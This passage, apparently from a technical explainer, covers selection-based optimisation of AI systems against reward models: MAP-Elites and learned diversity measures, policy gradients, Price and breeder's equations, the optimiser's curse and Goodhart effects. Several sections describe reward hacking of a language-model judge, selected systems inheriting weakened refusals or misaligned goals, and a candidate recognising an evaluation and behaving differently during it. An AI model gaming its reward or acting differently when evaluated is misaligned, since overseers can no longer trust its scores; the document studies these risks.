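The comparison gives mixed evidence for islands. REvolve, run here with benchmark scores instead of human ratings, ranked highest of the six published methods on three of the four groups of tasks. But ERA-S, which keeps only the best program from each round, ranked above it.

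### How a population loses its variety

Mouret and Clune observe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) that evolutionary searches tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions, even with techniques that encourage diversity. Copying alone can cause this. Suppose each generation drops the lower half of a population of 32 and keeps two copies of each candidate in the upper half. If one candidate and its copies always score highest, there will be 2 of them after one generation and 4 after two, and they will fill the population after five.

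A candidate with a small lead will take over as quickly as one with a large lead, as long as the evaluation can detect the difference. Even a tiny bonus for wordiness, earned on every prompt, can give a candidate that lead. After the takeover, crossover has almost nothing to combine, and a search like Model Swarms stops. Islands delay the takeover, but a high-scoring migrant can repeat it on each island.

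Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites algorithm prevents a complete takeover by making candidates compete only with others that have similar traits. The designer chooses some traits and divides each into ranges, forming a grid. Each cell holds the best candidate found so far with that combination of traits. The algorithm repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a variant of its occupant, and measures the variant's traits and fitness. The variant takes the matching cell if that cell is empty or its occupant has a lower fitness.

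For a search over AI systems, the traits could be the average length and the tone of a candidate's answers to the shared prompts. An invented 3 by 3 archive might contain these proxy scores:

| Tone | Short answers | Medium answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Neutral | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Friendly | empty | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The search now produces three children. One gives short, friendly answers and scores 0.2. It takes the empty cell, although it has the lowest score in the archive. Another gives short, formal answers, scores 0.5 and replaces the occupant that scored 0.3. The third gives long, neutral answers and scores 1.3, which is higher than the scores in seven cells. MAP-Elites discards it because the occupant of its own cell has 1.5. A search that kept the three highest-scoring candidates would have kept those with 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3, all of which write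 long answers.

Some cells may stay empty because no candidate can have that combination of traits, or because the search never finds one. A variant of the candidate in one cell can also belong in a different cell and replace a weaker candidate there. In Mouret and Clune's experiments, which they call preliminary, MAP-Elites often found a better single solution than ordinary searches did, perhaps because it explored more widely.

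The grid grows quickly with the number of traits. Three traits with ten ranges each make 1,000 cells, so filling every cell once, with 200 prompts per candidate, would take at least 200,000 responses.

### Learning what counts as different

The designer of a grid has to decide which differences matter, and for images or conversation this can be as hard as writing down what "good" means. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn the traits from judgements of similarity. Their method, QDHF, presents three candidates and asks whether the second or the third is more like the first. It then trains a function that places each candidate at a point on a map, with this penalty if the answer is the second:

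max(0, m + D₁₂ − D₁₃)

D₁₂ and D₁₃ are the distances on the map from the first candidate to the other two, and m is a fixed margin. With a margin of 0.5 and distances of 0.4 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.3. It falls to zero if training moves the third candidate to a distance of 0.9. MAP-Elites then uses the map's coordinates as its traits. The first candidates in a search are usually poor, and differences among them may be a poor guide to differences among good ones, so QDHF collects new judgements and retrains the map as the search proceeds.

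Ding and colleagues first tested the method on a robot arm that has to reach many positions and on neural networks that steer a robot through a maze. A program simulated the human judgements by comparing positions. The table shows the QD score, the sum of the best fitness in each cell of a grid based on the true positions. The last row gives AURORA's best result in each column. AURORA is a method that learns traits without judgements.

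| Source of the traits | Arm, all candidates found | Arm, final archive | Maze, all candidates found | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| QDHF trained once, at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| AURORA | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |

Over the whole search, QDHF found almost as much variety as a search that used the true positions, but its final archive kept much less of that variety. In the maze, repeated retraining gave no advantage in the final archive's variety. A developer who plans to have people inspect the archive should therefore also record the candidates it discards.

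The third task was to find varied images for a text prompt with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Fitness was the score from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. The similarity judgements came from DreamSim, a model trained on human judgements. The average distance between images was 0.517 with QDHF and 0.405 with best-of-n, and QDHF did not lower the CLIP score. In a blind study with 50 participants, people preferred QDHF's sets 58.4% of the time and the best-of-n sets 31.9%.

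*Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivHF, which also presents three candidates but has the judge pick both the most similar pair and the most different pair. This ranks all three pairs by similarity. A Bradley-Terry formula then relates these choices to distances on the map.

They compared DivHF with QDHF's penalty on four simulated walking robots, where the trait that mattered was how long each foot touched the ground. The table shows how often each learned map ranked all three pairs correctly, which guessing would do 16.7% of the time, and the QD score as a percentage of the score with the true trait.

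| Robot | DivHF, correct rankings | QDHF, correct rankings | DivHF, QD score | QDHF, QD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 56.3% | 35.6% | 33% | 31% |
| Walker2D | 65.5% | 55.8% | 50% | 53% |
| Ant | 71.9% | 61.2% | 35% | 33% |
| Humanoid | 31.2% | 31.0% | 48% | 29% |

DivHF usually learned a more accurate map than QDHF, but this brought only a small gain in variety on two robots and none on Walker2D. Both methods fell far short of the true trait. The comparison also left out QDHF's repeated retraining, which had made a large difference on the robot arm. A program answered all 25,000 questions in the training set, which would take a person about 70 hours at ten seconds each.

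### A language model that writes, sorts and judges

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) uses language models for every step of MAP-Elites. The candidates are short texts, such as stories about a spy and a politician. One language model writes new texts based on existing ones. Another sorts each text into a cell by traits the researchers name in plain words, such as romance or horror, and judges its quality by answering a yes-or-no question. The probability it assigns to "yes" determines the text's fitness. The approach needs no similarity judgements, but researchers still have to choose the traits.

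People rated the results on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced each text. Texts from the archive averaged 3.90, compared with 3.53 for a search that selected on quality alone. But texts written from three fixed examples, without any search, averaged 4.13. Each average comes from only 15 texts. On a combined measure of quality and variety, the archive scored 0.772, the fixed examples 0.767, and the quality-only search 0.650.

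The judge's scores generally rose with the human ratings, but the correlation disappeared among texts with the highest scores, between 0.995 and 1. The researchers suspect reward hacking through phrases that the judge overrated.

When the search began with texts the model had written from scratch instead of hand-written examples, the average human rating fell from 3.90 to 2.23, and texts were poor across the archive's cells. The archive's total score, based on the judge's scores, was not clearly lower, so it understated how much the starting texts mattered.

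A cruder judge, which scored each text by its similarity to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", produced even worse results. The highest-scoring texts came to resemble that phrase, and human ratings in the four versions of this search averaged between 1.3 and 2.3.

### What an archive does for over-optimisation

An archive helps most when one of its traits captures the reward model's error. Suppose a length bias in the 3 by 3 example has added 0.3 to the scores of candidates with medium answers and 0.9 to those with long ones. Without the bias, the neutral candidate with long answers would fall from 1.5 to 0.6, and the best candidate in the grid would be the neutral one with medium answers, at 0.8. MAP-Elites still has that candidate, but a search that kept only the three candidates with the highest proxy scores has lost it.

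The reward model still gives the long answers the higher score, so it cannot identify the better candidate. People have to compare the candidates in the cells. With nine cells, they could compare every pair in 36 matches, using the same kind of pairwise judgements and ratings as REvolve.

If none of the chosen traits captures the reward model's error, every cell can have the same problem. A reward model that overrates flattery will favour the most flattering candidate among both those with short answers and those with long ones. People would then choose from nine flattering candidates whose answers differ in length and tone. The poor texts across the story archive show that variety on the chosen traits does not guarantee quality.

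Dividing the candidates among cells makes selection somewhat less severe. The story search produced 2,000 texts for an archive of 20 cells, or about 100 per cell if they had spread evenly. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the best of 100 would lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 2,000 about 3.4. The cell winners would be less extreme than a single overall winner, but still strongly selected for whatever the judge overrates.

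An archive can also fill up with candidates that scored well by luck, so a developer should rescore them on new prompts before showing them to people.

An archive is most useful for letting people choose a final system from it, but the published studies do not test this use. In the image study, people compared whole sets of images, and in the story study they rated five texts from each run. In a direct test, some people would choose a system from an archive, and others would compare it with the system that had the highest proxy score.

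## How selection differs from gradient training

A developer can use a reward model to improve an AI system in three ways. They can backpropagate through the reward model, use policy-gradient training to make high-scoring responses more probable, or run a search that totals each system's scores and copies the systems with the highest totals. These methods use different information from the scores and have different side effects.

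### Backpropagating through the reward model

A reward model is a neural network, so backpropagation can calculate how a small change in any part of its input would change the score. If the input is an image, the calculation can continue back into the image generator. The effect of one generator weight θ on the score r is

∂r/∂θ = Σ_k (∂r/∂y_k) (∂y_k/∂θ)

where y_k is the brightness of pixel k. An image with a million pixels supplies a million values of ∂r/∂y_k, so one evaluation shows how to raise the score at every pixel. It also shows how to exploit the reward model's errors. If a faint speckle would raise the score, the gradient points towards the speckle.

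This doesn't work directly for text, because a language model outputs whole tokens. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves the chosen token unchanged and occasionally switches it to another, so the output has no useful derivative. Researchers can work around this by giving the reward model blends of tokens, but PPO and GRPO avoid the problem altogether.

PPO and GRPO backpropagate only through the models being trained, such as the language model. They do not differentiate the reward model, though people often assume they do. They use only the number it outputs, which a person or a short program could supply instead.

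### The policy-gradient formula

Policy-gradient training aims to raise the average score of the responses a model writes to a prompt:

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is a possible response, r(x, y) is its proxy score, and π_θ(y|x) is the probability that a model with weights θ writes it. Changing the weights changes the probabilities, but the score of any given response stays the same. Only π needs differentiating, and because ∇π = π ∇log π, the result is

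∇J(θ) = E[r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)]

Here ∇ denotes the derivatives with respect to all the weights, and E is the average over responses sampled from the model. The formula contains r but no derivative of r. Wolfe derives the standard expression for language models in *REINFORCE*. Evolution strategies use the same step with the logarithm but average over noisy weights instead of sampled responses.

Suppose a model writes response A 80% of the time and response B 20% of the time, and a single weight sets the log-odds of B. Raising that weight makes B more probable. The score is 1 for A and 3 for B.

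| Sampled response | Probability | Score | ∇log π | Update from the raw score | Update after subtracting the average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1 | −0.2 | −0.20 | +0.08 |
| B | 20% | 3 | 0.8 | +2.40 | +1.28 |
| Average | | 1.4 | 0 | +0.32 | +0.32 |

With raw scores, sampling A makes A more probable even though it is the worse response, and the average update favors B only because sampling B produces a much larger update. Subtracting the average score of 1.4 gives A an advantage of −0.4 and B an advantage of 1.6. Sampling either response now makes B more probable, and the average update is unchanged.

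*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, drew several responses to each problem and subtracted the group's mean reward, much as GRPO does. When the rewards come from a reward model, this subtraction removes the arbitrary constant that the model adds to its scores for each prompt.

A response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so the simplest version of gradient training multiplies every token's gradient by the same advantage. If a 500-token answer fails because of one wrong step, training makes all 500 tokens less probable. Over many samples, the updates roughly cancel for tokens that appear equally often in good and bad answers.

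### How much information a score carries

Thinking Machines compares training methods by how much information they provide. In supervised training, every token of an example provides some information, so the total grows with the length of the text. In policy-gradient training, each response provides a single advantage value, however long the response is. At one bit per response, a run with about 10,000 maths problems and 32 responses to each provided only about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, and adapters that small learned as well as full fine-tuning did. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) also notes that a response can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and end in a single pass or fail.

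Selection gets even less information from each response. Suppose a search scores 20 candidates on 200 prompts each and keeps four. There are 4,845 ways to choose four candidates from 20, so the choice carries at most about 12 bits. A complete ranking of the 20 would carry at most 61. If each response provides one bit, policy-gradient training would get about 4,000 bits from the same 4,000 responses.

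These figures don't predict which method will work better. Qiu and colleagues matched or beat GRPO with the same number of responses, although a later replication favoured GRPO. They also cite a 2019 theoretical analysis by Vemula and colleagues, in which the difficulty of exploring grows with the square of the number of weights when the search changes weights, and with the fourth power of the episode's length when it varies actions. Thirty noisy copies were enough to search billions of weights, which should be hopeless on this analysis. The number of weights therefore seems to be a poor measure of how hard a trained model is to fine-tune.

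### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published a general formula in 1970 for the effect of selection on a population. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

- z is a parent's value for some trait, such as the average length of its responses, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's mean from one generation to the next.
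- w is the parent's share of the next generation divided by its share of the present one, so it averages 1. Biologists call this relative fitness. It is different from the proxy score, which in a search determines how many descendants a candidate gets.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance, the mean of w × z minus the mean of w times the mean of z. It is positive if parents with high values of the trait leave more descendants.
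- Δz is the average trait value of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own value.
- E is the average over all parents.

The covariance term is the part of the change due to selection. The other term, transmission, covers differences between parents and offspring, including those from mutation and crossover.

In the two-adapter example, the first generation had five candidates, and only B and C survived. The second generation consisted of B, C, a mutation of each, and H, a crossover of the two. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, explains that a descendant with several ancestors counts fractionally towards each. B and C therefore each account for 2.5 of the five places. Their relative fitness is 2.5, and that of the other three candidates is zero.

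| Trait | Mean in generation 1 | Selection | Transmission | Mean in generation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Brevity strength | 0.48 | +0.22 | +0.02 | 0.72 |
| Friendliness strength | 0.52 | −0.22 | +0.10 | 0.40 |

Selection caused the whole rise in the proxy score. Mutation and crossover produced both the best candidate, F, and the worst of the second generation, G, but didn't change the average. Friendliness fell because B and C happened to be less friendly than the rest.

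Van Veelen and colleagues liken the Price equation to a footballer's advice to win by scoring more goals than the other team, which is true but contains nothing the players didn't already know. Gardner accepts that the equation alone yields no predictions, because it follows from the definitions of its terms, but he values it as a general definition of selection. In a search over AI systems, it separates the effect of choosing parents from the effect of altering them, but a developer must still measure both effects.

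### The breeder's equation

Prediction requires further assumptions. Animal and plant breeders use

R = h² S

S, the selection differential, is the selected parents' mean minus the population's mean. R, the response, is the offspring's mean minus the same population mean. The heritability h² is the share of a trait's variation that comes from inherited differences whose effects add together. If the selected parents average 10 points above the population mean and h² is 0.3, their offspring should average 3 points above it.

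*forqs* (2013), a genetics simulator, tested the equation under favourable conditions. The simulated trait depended on ten genes with equal, additive effects. The response to selection matched the equation at heritabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with 20% to 80% of individuals selected.

A copied AI system inherits its parent's weights exactly, so low heritability has a different cause than it does in animals. In *Heritability in Morphological Robot Evolution* (2021), which applies heritability measures to evolved robots, the environment usually has very little influence on how an individual develops. For a copied language model, the part of fitness that descendants don't inherit comes mainly from luck in the prompts and sampled responses. If true differences between candidates have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the random error has a standard deviation of 0.1, heritability (h²) is 0.04/(0.04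 + 0.01), or 0.8. Merging models can lower it further, because a blend of two good models isn't necessarily good.

To predict true quality when a search selects on a proxy, breeders' notation needs one more symbol. *The value of early root development traits in breeding programs* gives the response as

R = i r σ

where i is the selection intensity, r is the accuracy and σ is the standard deviation of the inherited trait. In a search over AI systems, r is the correlation between fitness and true quality. It falls if the evaluation is noisy or if the reward model is wrong.

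If fitness follows a normal distribution, the share of candidates selected determines i. *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* gives the rule, which is the height of the normal curve at the cutoff divided by the share selected. The cutoff for the top 20% is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, where the curve's height is 0.280, so i is 0.280/0.20 = 1.40. With a correlation of 0.7 and full inheritance, true quality rises by

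1.40 × 0.7 = 0.98 standard deviations

in one generation. In a small population the figure is slightly lower. The best four of 20 average about 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, which would raise quality by 0.93.

### Traits that rise without anyone asking

The same calculation applies to every inherited trait that correlates with fitness. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* uses the term correlated response for a change in a trait that breeders did not select for. Suppose answer length has a correlation of 0.4 with fitness. Keeping the top 20% then raises average length by 1.40 × 0.4 = 0.56 standard deviations. If candidates' average lengths have a standard deviation of 30 words, the average answer gets about 17 words longer.

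Stronger selection increases both effects. The table takes its selection intensities from *Quantitative genetic analysis reveals potential to breed for improved white clover growth* and gives responses in standard deviations.

| Share kept | Selection intensity | Rise in true quality | Rise in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 1.44 | 0.82 |

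The ratio of the two increases is the same in every row, so if these correlations hold, a developer cannot raise quality without also raising length just by changing how many candidates survive. We also can't tell from the correlations whether length is harmful. Longer answers might really be more useful, the reward model might overrate them, or the best candidates might be wordy for an unrelated reason.

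Policy-gradient training also favours traits that correlate with the score, but it compares responses to the same prompt. Selection compares whole systems, and a survivor passes on everything in its weights. Suppose the best-scoring adapter in a population was trained on data that weakened its refusals of dangerous requests. Its copies will have weak refusals too, even if the search never uses a dangerous prompt. Policy-gradient training on the same harmless prompts could also weaken refusals, but only through its own weight updates, whereas selection can spread damage that already exists.

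### Drift and the loss of variation

A trait can also change without any correlation with fitness, because a small group of parents may not be representative of the population. If a search picks four parents from 20, their average for such a trait will typically differ from the population's by about 0.46 standard deviations, in a random direction. That is nearly as large as the rise in length in the example. With 400 parents from a population of 2,000, the typical shift would be about 0.04.

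Biologists call this random change genetic drift. The shifts accumulate because each generation starts where the previous one ended. If mutation kept the variation constant, ten generations with four parents would typically move the trait by about 1.5 standard deviations. A developer who sees an unexpected change in tone or refusals therefore can't conclude that the reward model favoured it. Repeating the search with different random seeds would help, since drift would go a different way each time and a correlated response would usually go the same way.

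Selection also reduces the variation it depends on. Suppose a very large population goes through three rounds that each keep the top 20%, with no mutation and no new evaluations. Two rounds leave the top 4% of the original population and three leave the top 0.8%, for which the selection intensities are 2.15 and 2.74. With a correlation of 0.7, the total gain in quality is 0.98 standard deviations after one round, 1.51 after two and 1.92 after three, so the rounds add 0.98, 0.53 and 0.41.

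Mutation can replace the lost variation, but it may need many generations to do so after strong selection, as Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, explains for biological populations. His general formula also shows why a population can get stuck. Leaving out momentum and noise, it is

Δθ̄ = M f

where θ̄ is the population's average set of parameters and f is the slope of fitness with respect to each parameter. M is the covariance matrix, which records how much the parameters vary and how far they vary together. If two parameters vary independently and have equal slopes, but one has a tenth of the other's standard deviation, selection moves it only a hundredth as far. If it doesn't vary at all, selection cannot move it, however much a change would improve the score.

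For plain gradient ascent, M is the step size, which is the same in every direction. Gradient ascent can therefore change a parameter even when every existing model has the same value for it. Policy-gradient training has a different limit, because it can only reinforce responses that the model sometimes writes.

### Evolution strategies between selection and gradient training

Like a search that selects whole systems, an evolution strategy gives each noisy copy of a model a single total score. But it uses those scores to update one set of weights, as gradient training does.

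The Price equation makes the connection exact. Give noisy copy n the relative fitness w_n = 1 + cZ_n, where Z_n is the z-score of its total and c is a constant. Z-scores average zero, so these values average 1, as the equation requires. The selection term for the weights is then

Cov(w, θ + σε) = cσ (1/N) Σ Z_n ε_n

which is the evolution-strategy update with a learning rate of α = cσ. In the earlier example with three perturbations, α was 0.05 and σ was 0.1, so c is 0.5. The z-scores of 1.34, −0.27 and −1.07 become relative fitnesses of 1.67, 0.87 and 0.47. Weighting the three copies by these values shifts their average strengths by (0.047, −0.024), the same as the update.

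The settings that Qiu and colleagues used on Countdown also give c = 0.5, so a copy with a z-score below −2 would have negative fitness, which is impossible in a biological population.

An evolution strategy avoids the usual loss of variation by discarding every copy after the update and drawing fresh noise around the new weights. In the simple version, the noise scale never changes. CMA-ES adjusts it, and Frank describes how that algorithm keeps enough variation for the search to continue.

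With enough copies, the results can approach those of gradient training. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a large population performed almost as well as stochastic gradient descent on an image network with about three million weights.

| | Backpropagation through the reward model | Policy gradient | Evolution strategy | Selection of whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
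| Differentiates the reward model | yes | no | no | no |
| Differentiates the AI system | yes | yes | no | no |
| What one value gives credit to | part of a response | one response | one noisy copy | one candidate |
| Source of new behaviour | the gradient | sampled tokens | noise in the weights | mutation and crossover |
| Can alter program code | no | no | no | yes |

Coarse credit assignment is a handicap when a candidate has unrelated strengths and weaknesses. If a candidate gives better medical advice than its parent but writes worse poetry, selection must keep or drop both changes, though crossover might separate them in a later generation. Policy-gradient training can reinforce the good medical answers and discourage the bad poems in the same update. However, Qiu and colleagues cite studies suggesting that assigning credit to individual tokens is difficult for language models and possibly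 unhelpful.

Selection can reach some solutions that gradient training would miss. Plain gradient ascent usually converges to a nearby local optimum, while a mutation or merge can place a child far from its parents, beyond a region of poor scores. Most such jumps fail, but the search still has to evaluate each child.

Searches without gradients are also easier to divide among machines. For an evolution strategy with 30 copies, the machines need to exchange only 30 random seeds and 30 scores per update. Policy-gradient training can also generate responses in parallel, but the machines must then combine gradients with one entry for every trained weight. Thinking Machines estimates that full fine-tuning usually requires ten times as many accelerators as running the model, partly because it must store gradients and other training values for each weight. Training only a LoRA adapter removes most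 of that difference.

Policy gradients, evolution strategies and selection are sensitive to different kinds of noise. Policy-gradient estimates become noisier as responses get longer, because a single reward reflects more random choices. An evolution strategy with greedy decoding avoids this noise, but weights that don't affect the reward drift at random. Noise affects selection only if it changes which candidates survive, in which case a candidate that survives by luck passes on all its weights.

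### What selected systems come to pursue

The equations describe how traits spread, but not what a capable system selected for a high score would try to achieve. Some writers on AI risk use human evolution to think about this question. Natural selection favoured people with high inclusive genetic fitness, a measure of how many copies of their genes they pass on directly or by helping relatives. Yet few people try to maximise it. Many use contraception, and most men who know that donating sperm would spread their genes choose not to.

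People want sex, children and the safety of the children they have. Those desires led to descendants in the conditions where humans evolved, but technology has since weakened the connection. By analogy, selecting AI systems for a high score would produce systems that pursue things that accompanied a high score during the search. In new circumstances, pursuing those things could stop producing what the developer wanted.

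The arithmetic of correlated traits supports the first part of this argument, though it doesn't show that a harmful goal is likely. An inherited goal spreads if it leads to high-scoring responses, whether or not the developer intended it. If two goals lead to the same responses on every search prompt, selection cannot favor either one, and which one survives may depend on random drift.

Critics object that genetic fitness was never a target. If a breeder who likes pale moths lets only the palest reproduce, genes for paleness have high fitness, but the breeder is selecting for paleness, and fitness only measures how strongly. In nature, the favoured trait can also change. Soot from factories made dark peppered moths harder for birds to see in English cities, and pale moths regained the advantage when the air became cleaner.

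These critics argue that selection favoured people who wanted sex and cared for their children, and that most people still do. They consider contraception a poor counterexample because people limited the size of their families long before it existed, sometimes by infanticide. A developer, unlike nature, can keep the selection criterion constant, so AI systems might keep the selected behaviour even more reliably than humans have. The critics therefore treat the human case as weak evidence for optimism.

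In a search that uses a reward model, however, the constant criterion is the proxy score, including its errors. If the reward model overrates flattery in every generation and systems reliably inherit their traits, the search will keep producing flattering systems. The objection addresses the worry that systems will abandon what the search selected for, but the search may still have selected for the wrong thing.

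Another reassuring argument is that evolution's success should be judged by the whole species. Humans became intelligent enough to stop reproducing, but there are now billions of them, so evolution has succeeded by any reasonable count of genes. Individuals who don't want children aren't evidence of failure, because evolution works by trying many imperfect variants.

The opposing side replies that the same history fits many possible targets. Selection might have favoured copies of DNA molecules, or copies of genetic information in any medium. If people someday moved their minds into computers and gave up biological bodies, they would fail completely by the first measure but might do well by the second. More capable systems would have more opportunities to create situations where the possible targets differ like this. Optimists answer that a speculative future can't count as evidence against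 a record of success.

An AI developer usually deploys one candidate, so success across a population is also a weak standard. The highest-scoring candidate could have unacceptable goals even if the average candidate's goals are acceptable.

Others doubt that evolution is a useful analogy for machine learning. Evolution selects genomes, and a genome only builds a brain, which then learns for decades. Gradient training changes the network itself, often every second or faster, so it may be more like learning within a lifetime. Selecting whole AI systems is closer to evolution in how it assigns credit, but a candidate's weights determine its responses directly, without a period of learning in between. REvolve is a closer match because its search selects reward programs by how well the policies trained on them drive, while each policy learns only from the score its program computes.

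Most participants accept that a system selected for a score may or may not want that score. They disagree about how often a mismatch between what the system wants and what it was selected for would be dangerous. Human evolution is a single case, and it differs from AI training in many ways.

A developer could get more direct evidence by selecting candidates with a reward model that favours long answers, then telling the selected candidates that the scoring now favours short ones. Candidates that write long answers only from habit should continue to do so. A switch to short answers would be harder to interpret, because a candidate might be seeking a high score or trying to give the user what they seem to want.

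## Why the winner's score overstates its quality

A search keeps the candidate with the highest proxy score from the reward model. That candidate is usually better than average, but its score usually overstates its quality, because a candidate whose score is too high needs less true quality to rank first.

### The winner of 100 candidates

Write a candidate's proxy score P as its true quality Q plus an error E:

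P = Q + E

Suppose Q and E follow independent normal distributions across the candidates, with means of zero and standard deviations σ_Q and σ_E. To predict quality from the score, find the number k for which the remainder Q − kP has no correlation with P. The covariance of Q and P is σ_Q² and the variance of P is σ_Q² + σ_E², so

k = σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)

Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the remainder averages zero at every score. A candidate with score p therefore has expected quality kp.

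The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their sum, the score, has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner scores about 3.55 on average. Quality accounts for half the variance in scores, so the winner's expected quality is half its score, or about 1.77. If the error's standard deviation is 2 instead, the winner scores about 5.61 on average, but quality accounts for only one fifth of the variance and the winner's expected quality falls to about 1.12. The less accurate reward model therefore gives the winner a higher score even though its expected quality is lower. If the developer could select on true quality, the winner's expected quality would be about 2.51.

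Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. The errors average zero over all 100 candidates, but the winner's error is positive on average. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes a correction as possible in theory but hard in practice.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests Bayesian reasoning as the remedy, which here means multiplying each score by k. If k is the same for every candidate, this corrects the developer's expectations but doesn't change the winner. If some scores are noisier than others, k is smaller for the noisier ones, and the winner can change. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.2, scores vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model has no errors of its own. Candidate A averages 0.3 on 200 prompts and candidate B averages 0.5 on 20. For A, k is 0.89 and the expected quality is 0.27. For B, k is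 0.44 and the expected quality is 0.22, so A is the better choice.

This calculation requires knowing the size of the error. A developer can estimate the noise caused by the choice of prompts from how much the scores vary, but estimating the reward model's own errors requires new human judgements.

### Luck in the prompts and bias in the reward model

A candidate can win by luck alone. If 20 identical candidates each answer a different random set of 200 prompts, and their average scores have a standard error of 0.07, the highest score will on average be about 1.87 standard errors, or 0.13, above their shared true mean. Using four times as many prompts would halve this overestimate.

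Testing on more prompts doesn't reduce the reward model's systematic errors. The table shows the expected winner of 20 candidates when true quality and systematic error each have a standard deviation of 0.2, and luck adds a standard error of 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts.

| Part of the winner's score | 200 prompts | 800 prompts | Unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.256 | 0.262 | 0.264 |
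| Systematic error | 0.256 | 0.262 | 0.264 |
| Luck | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Total | 0.544 | 0.532 | 0.528 |

Unlimited prompts would improve the winner's true quality by only 3%. Testing the winner on new prompts would not remove the systematic error either. In the 200-prompt case, that error is 0.256, and the winner's score would drop by 0.032 on average.

### Why independent normal error never makes quality fall

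In the normal model, k is always positive, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. More candidates widen the gap between the winner's score and its quality, but the score and quality both keep rising.

| Candidates | Score, error SD 1 | Quality, error SD 1 | Score, error SD 2 | Quality, error SD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 4.18 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
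| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.25 | 1.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 10.87 | 2.17 |

These are averages, and results vary between searches. With 100 candidates and an error standard deviation of 2, the winner's true quality is below the population average about 11% of the time.

Gao and colleagues used this model to interpret their experiments, in which the gold score rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. Independent normal error cannot cause such a fall, so they concluded that the errors had a different distribution or that something else was involved.

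### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, usually appears in the form "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide its effects into four kinds:

- Regressional: choosing a high proxy score also selects for error. The normal model describes this effect, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure.
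- Extremal: selection reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. They give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
- Causal: someone changes the proxy by a route that doesn't improve the goal, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching anything more.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the measure. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where officials paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

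Choosing among existing AI systems can produce regressional and extremal effects, and a search that also creates candidates can add causal ones. If confident answers tend to be right because well-informed models are confident, a mutation that instructs a model to sound confident can raise its score without making it better informed. An adversarial effect would require a candidate that recognises the evaluation and behaves differently during it. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for this, and warned that their results might not hold for more capable ones.

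Manheim and Garrabrant mostly analyse a simple rule that accepts everything above a threshold. They note in a footnote that evolutionary selection, where earlier selections determine which candidates appear next, is an important case, but they don't model it.

### Errors with heavy tails

Quality can fall if very large errors are not rare enough. A distribution has a heavy right tail if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. Normal distributions have light tails.

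Suppose a candidate's score is the sum of its quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the candidate scores 10, a quality of 5 with an error of 5 is about 72 billion times as likely as a quality of 0 with an error of 10. The most likely explanation for a high score is that both the quality and the error are high.

Now suppose the error is heavy-tailed, with a density proportional to 1/x⁴ for large x. An error of 10 is only 16 times rarer than an error of 5, but a quality of 5 is still about 268,000 times rarer than a quality of 0. A score of 10 is therefore about 17,000 times as likely to come from a quality of 0 and an error of 10 as from a quality of 5 and an error of 5. A very high score is now evidence of a huge error and provides almost no information about quality.

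*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result for candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. It assumes that the error in the score is independent of quality. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the expected quality of these candidates returns to the population average. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper bound, their expected quality grows without limit.

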